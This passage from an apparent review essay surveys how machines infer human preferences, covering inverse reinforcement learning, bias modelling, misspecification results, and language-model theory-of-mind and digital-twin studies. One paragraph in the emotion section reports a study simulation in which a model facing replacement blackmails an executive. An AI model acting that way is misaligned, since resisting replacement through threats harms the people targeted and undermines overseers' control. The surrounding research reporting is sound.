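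The mistake is hard to correct. If someone takes the alien aside and calmly explains it, the alien will give the explanation no weight and may calmly agree out of politeness. If people shout the correction in public instead, the alien may notice that they planned the outburst and correctly conclude that it is less sincere than most. Its theory would then become more elaborate and even harder to change.

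Suppose the woman quietly tells a friend at home that she wants to quit, but shouts at an anti-smoking campaigner in the street that she loves cigarettes. The alien would conclude that she wants to smoke. One commenter on the thought experiment doubted that the alien is always wrong, because some people say what they really think only when they are upset.

Other commenters suggested ways for the alien to find its mistake. It could pick a fact that people have reason to lie about and check which kind of speech is more often true. If people deny their debts in public but admit them in private, bank records will show that private speech is more reliable about debts. Armstrong answers that the psychologists who design such experiments start with a human theory of mind. The alien could probably run this experiment without one, but it has no similar record of what the woman wants, so it would have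 to assume that the kind of speech that is more reliable about debts is also more reliable about wishes.

A commenter also suggested that the alien ignore what people say and trade with them instead. Armstrong objected that a trader without a good model of human irrationality would draw absurd conclusions, such as that people do not want to be rich, since they ignore so many chances to make money. The commenter replied that the alien could point out an opportunity and see whether people take it. That would show whether people had missed the opportunity or did not want it, but the woman already knows what the shop sells, so an alien trading with her would probably sell her cigarettes.

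The most promising reply is that the alien could learn from labelled examples. A new factory worker who hears a colleague say several times a day that a machine is "flooping" may gradually learn that this usually involves a certain noise and a loose belt. The commenter who described this case thinks an alien could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to be accepted", and eventually the general idea of wanting. Some cases would be unclear, as they are for humans. Armstrong disagrees because he thinks goals, unlike doorknobs, are interpretations that people place on an agent. But the commenter's proposal allows for this, since the labels contain those interpretations. The disagreement is partly about how many labels the alien would need and how well it would handle cases unlike the examples.

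### Writing human biases into the model

Engineers can supply the assumptions by describing the mistakes people make. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for temptation, which they modelled with hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how strongly they discount. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when it becomes available.

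In one of their examples, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. Suppose *k* is 1, the shop is three steps away and the café is four, and she values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at the café at 10. From where she starts, the café is the better destination, at 10/5 = 2 against 6/4 = 1.5. When she reaches the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth 10/2 = 5.

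An observer can also infer Alice's preferences from her behaviour. If the café were worth less than 7.5 to her, she would not have set off for it, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past the shop. Under these assumptions, she prefers the café even though she ate a doughnut. The model can also explain why a second character, Beth, who foresees the temptation, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

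Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of participants thought so. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agreement is encouraging, but the participants were almost evenly divided, so matching them is not strong evidence that the model was right.

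In this method, engineers decide which biases to include and use people's answers as the test, so it relies on human judgement twice. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different test.

The list of biases may also omit the relevant one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A machine whose only model of bias was hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

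Researchers are still proposing new assumptions about how people behave. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with imperfect memories. It assumes they know how their surroundings work, and acknowledges that its account of memory is probably too simple for realistic behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, because people may still be learning.

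If the observer knows a person's bias, it can even help them infer what the person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever rewards lie near it, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and reveals their preference by heading for the larger reward.

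### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No list of biases will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the list cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. A wrong value of β, the rationality parameter, is harmless in one important respect, because the observer still ranks every possible policy in the right order.

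Two other errors, a wrong discount factor and a wrong belief about what actions lead to, are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that either error, however small, can produce a reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated one would be. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

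For example, take the account in which the woman enjoys buying cigarettes but hates having them at home the next evening. Her true discount factor is 0.90. An observer knows how much she enjoys buying them, but assumes a factor of 0.89 when inferring from her purchases how much she hates having them at home. She buys on 80% of evenings in both columns of the table.

| | Moderate amounts | Very large amounts |
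|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of buying | 2.29 | 901.39 |
| True cost the next evening | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost the observer infers | 1.01 | 1,011 |
| True net value of buying | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Net value using the inferred cost and her true discount factor | 1.38 | −8.72 |

The error hardly matters in the first column, but in the second the pleasure and the cost are both very large and nearly cancel, so an error of about 1% in the cost is enough to reverse the conclusion.

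Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny bias can cause an enormous error, but they had to construct that bias to distort exactly the actions the observer saw. Under a further condition, they show that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the real person's behaviour and the model's, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error. Roughly, this condition means that if raising the value of chocolate has already made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back. They admit that even simple navigation problems can violate it.

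Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumed near-perfect play therefore gave inaccurate estimates of where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the model more like the real players, its estimates steadily improved.

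In this game, the model had to infer only the position of the landing pad, so large pleasures and drawbacks that cancel out could not arise. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and for measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions.

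These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid it. Rawat and Rust report one such condition, from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that only one set of rewards fits the behaviour if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation. Like the economists' assumption that walking on is worth zero, this condition can rule out the woman's true rewards.

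In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate focus on finding out what people really want. They think that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow settings. Engineers with that aim therefore need to know how much error they have to remove and which kinds they can leave.

### Learning how people plan

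Engineers could also have a machine learn the biases instead of writing them down. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers. The network serves as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy.

In the first method, the machine receives 7,000 tasks, along with what the simulated person wanted and what they did in each. It adjusts the planner until the planner reproduces the behaviour, then freezes it. For another 1,000 tasks, it receives only the behaviour and adjusts the rewards until the frozen planner reproduces that too. The second method has no known rewards. The machine first trains the planner to behave optimally, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit what people do. Starting with an optimal planner builds in the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they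 want.

The simulated people walked around small grids with rewards on some of the squares. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. Half of all the simulated people also made random mistakes. The researchers scored each method by working out the best policy for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the true reward that policy would collect. On average, the first method achieved 89.5% of the maximum and the second 86.4%. The same network achieved 79.7% when trained to assume random mistakes and 67.0% when trained to assume perfect choices.

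They also tested how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls had changed. These are the results for the simulated person who always chose optimally:

| How the machine inferred the rewards | True reward achieved | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| With an exact formula for near-optimal planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
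| Learned both, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version with no starting assumption predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. The exact formula inferred the person's goals much better but predicted moves poorly. Its low prediction score is partly misleading, because several moves are often equally good and the person can take only one. Still, the version with no starting assumption is a clear case of an observer that predicts well but gets the person's goals wrong.

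The exact formula did better than the learned planners here because it matched this person. For an otherwise optimal person who made random mistakes, the formula achieved only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner is better than making the wrong assumption, but that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than adapting to people's biases improved it.

The first method depends on someone knowing what people want in the training tasks. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah called this unrealistic. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If people want the tickets, two for the same draw should be worth twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. An experimenter could then know the reward fairly precisely. This too rests on an assumption, that people value a chance of winning in proportion to its probability.

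Even if a machine learned the woman's planner perfectly from lottery tickets, that planner might not apply to cigarettes. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but expect people's biases to differ between kinds of task. She may be patient with money but impatient with nicotine. To learn her planner for cigarettes, the machine would need examples in which someone already knew whether she wanted to smoke.

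### Learning directly from labelled behaviour

A machine may not need a planner if it has enough examples of behaviour in which the rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises what a person did. Another uses this summary to estimate how much the person would value being in any given situation. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimates and the true rewards.

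Skalse and Abate provided part of the motivation by showing that an observer who assumes mistakes are random can be sure of identifying the best behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other. If the woman's 80 purchases are mistakes, she doesn't meet this condition. A network trained on labelled cases could learn that a smoker with such a record often wants to stop.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The network was given only gestures, in which an arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.903. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less, because copying the gestures never moves the object.

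The network also worked when the arm reached for a point on the opposite side from its goal, a simple version of the planner that always seeks the worst outcome. With labels, the network can learn that this arm points the wrong way. Random movements were a bigger problem because they destroy information that labels can't restore. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network recovered nearly all of the available reward from every kind of simulated person.

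Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a good enough network, the method approaches the best possible estimate from the behaviour it sees. This estimate is an average over everyone who would behave that way. Suppose 60% of smokers with the woman's record would rather not smoke, so that buying is worth −0.23 to them, and it is worth 1.39 to the other 40%. The average is

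0.6 × (−0.23) + 0.4 × 1.39 ≈ 0.42.

A machine that relied on this average would buy her cigarettes, although most people with her record would rather not smoke. Buying them minimises the expected loss, because the people who want cigarettes would lose more by going without than the others would by getting them. But the machine still would not know what this woman wants, and observing more evenings of the same kind would not help.

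The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. In practice, most failures came from gaps in the labels. If the labels did not cover some situations the robot could reach, the network sometimes gave those situations high rewards by mistake, and the robot headed for them. The method also needed many labels for difficult tasks. Its score for picking up and placing an object was 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, but 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 situations in each. In this comparison, the arm in the examples circled around the wrong place.

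The researchers knew the right labels because they had chosen the goals themselves. With real people, someone has to decide what each person wanted, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to get such labels from ratings, comparisons or facial expressions. If the labellers wrongly think smokers secretly want to quit, the network will learn to attribute that wish to smokers. Human judgement then enters mainly through the labels, and testing the network on labels from the same people will not reveal the mistake.

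### Inferring values from other values

Labels cannot cover everything people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, writes that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one either. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as health.

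He argues that people value many things because of what they lead to. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer who looks only at her choices might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. If it knows that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine works, it can explain why she went, and can also predict that she would like other protection against flu. His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

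*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*).

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. The impact is the difference the person thinks the outcome makes to the expected value of each other outcome *x*. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so the vaccination is worth 2 to her. If she thought she was immune anyway, it would be worth nothing.

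De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked this because they usually represent values with a single score for each outcome. Such a score can show that Miriam values both vaccination and health, but not that she values one because of the other. He also doubts that statistics about other people would be enough. They work well for recommending music, but not for events that have never happened or for wishes that depend on someone's personal circumstances.

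An observer that has never feared anything could work out that people would be unhappy about a scorpion, because scorpions sting, stings threaten health and people value health. But many people would be just as unhappy about a harmless spider, and the same reasoning would predict that they don't mind it. To predict their reaction, the observer would need to know that they dislike spiders for no further reason, so someone has to supply the basic values it reasons from.

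An observer could infer from the woman's concern for her health that she values quitting, and from her craving that she values the next cigarette. The formula can add these up only if the observer already knows how much each matters to her. De Font-Reaulx supports his argument with findings from neuroscience about how the brain calculates value, but he does not test the method on people's choices. The method relies on human judgement for the basic values and the model of what leads to what. He also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe that it is almost harmless. The formula describes what this person wants, but not whether helping them get it would be good for them.

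### Asking people

An observer can ask people what they want. The couples who predicted each other's opinions did far better by asking than by imagining. But an answer is also behaviour, so the observer still needs a model of how people answer questions, just as it needs a model of how they shop to learn from their purchases.

Companies that build chatbots already ask people on a large scale which of two answers is better. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program infers a reward function from people's choices. Someone may pick an answer because it is longer or sounds more confident. Researchers often use a single β for all comparisons, or adjust it for how difficult the comparison seems. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β depend on the particular answers, so that the program can rely less on a choice that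 a bias probably influenced. This requires someone to decide what counts as a bias, since a person may sincerely like long answers.

What a choice shows about a person's preferences also depends on what other options they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and study observers who are wrong about that set. In one example, a person picks a pack of peanuts at the supermarket. A robot that wrongly thinks cashews were also on the shelf may conclude that the person prefers peanuts to cashews. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for what they really want among the options the observer thinks they had, so the observer becomes more confident that they want the opposite.

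The same can happen with a direct question. If a doctor asks the woman whether she wants to quit smoking, she may feel that she can't say no, so her yes reveals very little. Most people would suspect this because they have been in similar situations. An observer that had never been embarrassed could discover it by comparing what patients tell their doctors with what they tell an anonymous survey. But it would have to assume that the survey answers are more sincere, and the alien got that kind of assumption wrong.

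Her answer may also depend on when the observer asks. She may say at breakfast that she wants to quit and at six in the evening that she wants a cigarette, and mean it both times. The observer could ask which answer to act on, but her reply to that might also depend on the time of day.

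## What language models learn about preferences from human text

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of which people wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to reply. They have no experience of smoking, but their training text includes smokers describing how they bought a packet an hour after deciding to quit, as well as medical advice, novels and family arguments about smoking. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what people did, while a language model's training text also includes how they and others interpreted it.

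Human text could supply some of the assumptions needed to infer preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too. But people who write about smokers like the woman often treat the wish to quit as sincere and the cigarette purchases as lapses. A program that predicts their sentences well has probably picked up this interpretation, which it can do without working it out or checking it. Language models are the closest thing so far to a test of Armstrong's optimistic case, in which a machine needs only a few labelled examples and learns the rest by reading.

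One objection is that language models learn how people talk about wanting, which may differ from what people want. People seldom write about some of their motives, and they often give conventional explanations for their behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that human text already contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model could learn these relations without having any emotions.

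For some purposes, the relations may be enough. People born without the ability to feel pain rated written descriptions of injuries normally, apparently using what others had told them. But in their editors' note to the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) doubt that theory of mind can easily be separated from the emotions and motives behind it in humans, and think it unclear whether the idea of separating them makes sense.

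If a model has learned only the common explanations of people's preferences, it should do well with typical people and badly with those who don't fit these explanations. Invented characters are a poor test of this because the writers who create them draw on the same explanations. A better test is to have the model predict real people's answers.

### Tests with invented characters

Most early research used invented characters. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. In the version he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Within weeks of the 2023 report, Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories made a model fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman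 made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, the model still answered "chocolate". In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of them, but not at recognising when someone has said something tactless. Adults sometimes fail altered versions of the tests too, so these failures may not distinguish models from people.

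Models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence, which ask questions such as what someone is likely to feel in a given situation or how best to calm an angry colleague. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. The test designers chose the correct answers using experts' opinions or theories of emotion. As with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, a high score therefore shows agreement about what people typically feel, which one would expect a model to learn from text.

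In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how models pass false-belief tests, focusing mainly on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024. They copied the activity of individual components from one story into another to see which components changed the answer. One group of components responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group also responded to out-of-date photographs and to code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes.

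Sahin and colleagues then took the signal for "out of date" from the photograph stories and added it to the belief stories. It changed the model's answers at least as strongly as the belief stories' own signal did, although signals transferred less well in other directions. In people, the temporo-parietal junction is more active for false beliefs than for out-of-date photographs. The model seems to rely largely on a general ability to notice that something is out of date, which doesn't require having wanted anything. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

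A model can know what a character believes and still wrongly predict what the character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked small models about both. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have been right half the time, so the model must have systematically preferred the wrong one. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%, so it evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

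Models can rely less on remembering similar stories when they play games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapted to the player's habits, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5, from August 2025, earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up with people when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three types of opponent. It did best against the most sophisticated type, while people did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated.

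*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two copies of a model could choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one copy plays a chef and the other a surgeon, and the words are "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "knife" is the natural choice. If the chef knows the surgeon's profession but the surgeon doesn't know the chef's, and both know this, they should choose "scalpel". If neither knows the other's profession, "time" is best because it has nothing to do with either.

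Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. In the second situation, most of the other 13 models made the best choice in only 20 to 30% of games, often because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know.

The stronger models can clearly keep track of what others know, and in some games they do this better than people. But the players already know that everyone wants to earn points or to match, so these results provide little evidence about how well models work out motives.

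### Representations of emotion

Knowing how the people in a text feel helps to predict the text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. They looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model their employer, Anthropic, released in 2025.

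Researchers chose 171 emotion words and had a language model write 1,200 short stories for each. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about one emotion, such as desperation, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a pattern of activity characteristic of desperation. Similar emotions had similar patterns, and the patterns differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, which are also the main differences psychologists find between human emotions.

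The patterns respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user still expressed only relief. An observer needs to notice that danger to judge what would serve the user.

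The patterns also affect what the model does. In one simulation, the model plays an assistant at a company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

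Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this term goes too far. They argue that a human emotion changes how a person thinks for a while, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They found no evidence of this in the model, where the patterns seem to influence the output in the same way as any other information. They conclude that the model has learned concepts of emotions, which is less than having emotions. They would not require a body or conscious feeling, but they would want to see a lasting change in the model's processing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds that changing the patterns would change the model's behaviour even if they were only concepts, since the model uses concepts to predict text.

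Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents emotions in much the same way whether the speaker is the assistant, the user or an invented "Person 1". Simulation theorists think people understand another person's fear by reusing their own. The model may do the reverse, learning about fear from the people in its training text and then applying the concept to the character it plays. If so, it could recognise fear and act afraid without having felt it. But its representations would look the same if it did feel something, so its success does not prove that an observer without feelings can recognise emotions.

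### Twins of real people

A digital twin is a language model that is given data about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such twins. The 1,784 participants were Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. Their twins, which used GPT-4.1 from April 2025, answered the same questions from the new studies.

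The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (difference between the answers) / (range of the scale).

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Even random answers do fairly well on this measure. If the person's answer is 4, random answers miss by 1.7 points on average, which gives an accuracy of about 0.71.

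The second measure is correlation, which shows, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins who gave higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in step with the people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
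| GPT-4.1, given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, given all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With no information about the person, GPT-4.1 achieved almost nine tenths of the full twins' improvement over random answers. It had learned a lot about how Americans in general answer questions. Giving the model the person's 500 earlier answers made it barely more accurate than giving it demographic facts such as age, income and religion, and the small difference could be due to chance. The earlier answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

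Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are wrong by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

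The language model's limitations only partly explain the low correlation. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the personal data do not seem to contain enough information to predict the new answers well. GPT-4.1 was given no one's answers to the new questions, yet its correlation matched that of the statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers. Its accuracy matched that of the statistical model trained on only about 75 people's answers.

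Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, but got the best results overall from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that digital twins of the same group of people had an accuracy of 0.765 when given only demographics and 0.757 when given 500 of the person's own answers. A few facts about a person also predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's own.

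Some evidence suggests that models fail to use information they have. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested gpt-5.4-nano, a small model from that year, by replacing the full list of a person's survey answers with a version that identified which ones mattered for each task. The share of the model's answers that were exactly right rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

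### Interviews and experiments as training data

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported better results in 2024, using GPT-4o and two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. They divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers and the twin matched 68%, the twin would score 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the scores for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with only demographic facts.

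The interview therefore added much more than the 500 answers did in the Columbia study, possibly because people in an interview explain why they think what they do. But Peng and colleagues note that the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions, which they could not check because the data are not public. They also warn that a model's training text may have included well-known surveys and experiments. The twins' score fell to 0.66 for economic games, in which people make decisions about money. This fits the objection that models learn how people talk better than how they act, although choices in a game may also be harder to predict than opinions.

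In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model that learned directly from people's choices. They took Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), this training improved predictions for new experiments and for people whose choices were not in the training data.

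Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to always give a certain answer. Centaur often kept predicting what people had done in the original experiment, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task. Bowers's criticism matters less for predicting ordinary choices, but Liu and Ding's matters for predicting what people will do when their situation changes. When Peng and colleagues built twins with Centaur, the twins did worse than those built with GPT, though the researchers say the older Llama model or the format of their questions may explain this.

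### Twins that are too rational

The Columbia twins also made fewer mistakes than people. They usually answered factual questions correctly, even when their human counterparts didn't. People often become more likely to choose a product if a similar but worse one appears beside it, but the twins did not. In a new experiment, they also didn't show people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. They showed it strongly in a famous experiment on the same tendency, probably because they had learned the result from their training text.

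Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same tendency in other models. They tested whether the twins reproduced 16 effects, mostly biases, found in the people's own answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 each 7, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b each 6, and Gemma 4 31B 5. In one experiment, people guess how many African countries there are after seeing an irrelevant number, which usually influences their guess. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time. In another, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk but prevents a greater one. Among the five models with reported figures, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

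These models were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate overall, but their correlations with people's answers to individual questions were mostly below 0.3. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes from personality tests that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

Models have surely been trained on text about these biases and could probably explain why an irrelevant number influences people's guesses, but they don't apply this knowledge when they answer as a particular person. Llama-3.1-8B similarly identified characters' mental states but mispredicted their behaviour. Like the friend who believes the woman wants to quit, a twin might predict every evening that she will walk past the shop, since that is the sensible thing to do.

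Some other errors also fit the idea that models learn the usual story. The Columbia twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of twins given only demographic facts than to the person's own. The twins were less accurate for people with strong political views, little education or low incomes. Their answers also correlated less with people's where some answers make a better impression than others. These weaknesses would matter if doctors used such a model to predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, since the patient may not be typical.

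Some of this may not come from the text. Companies train chatbots to be polite and well informed, which may make it harder for them to imitate someone who is neither. Today's best models are newer than those in these studies and may do better.

### Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer only motives that someone has listed in advance. In the food-truck example, the list did not include owing the cook money. A language model can suggest missing motives like this one because people have written about them.

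Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combined language models with inverse planning. In their task, an agent moves between rooms looking for somewhere to eat. It passes an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, reaches a room where it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second best.

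GPT-4o, a model from 2024, suggested 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each starting with a probability of 5%. It then estimated how likely each move would be if each hypothesis were true, and the program updated the probabilities using Bayes' theorem. The correct hypothesis ended at 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave the correct hypothesis 1.2%, below the initial 5%. Telling it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%. Two other ways of prompting it to reason made it more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, because the agent ended up eating it.

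The method could be useful in the case of the woman who buys cigarettes. Suppose a language model suggests that she is fond of smoking, that she wants to quit but gives in, or that she goes to the shop for company, and that all three are equally likely. The shopkeeper then goes on holiday, and a silent assistant takes over. The model estimates that she would walk past on 20% of evenings under either of the first two explanations, and on 90% under the third. If she walks past on two evenings in a row, the probability that she goes for company rises to

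0.9² / (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.9²) ≈ 91%.

The other two explanations remain equally likely, at about 4.5% each, because they predict the same behaviour. The language model also supplies the estimates of 20% and 90%, which serve as its planner. Bayes' theorem makes the calculation consistent, but the assumptions about people still come from what people have written.

### Behaviour as computer code

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use a language model to predict people's behaviour without attributing beliefs or desires to them. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script. To predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing, for example, it is usually enough to know that people wait for the green light and then walk.

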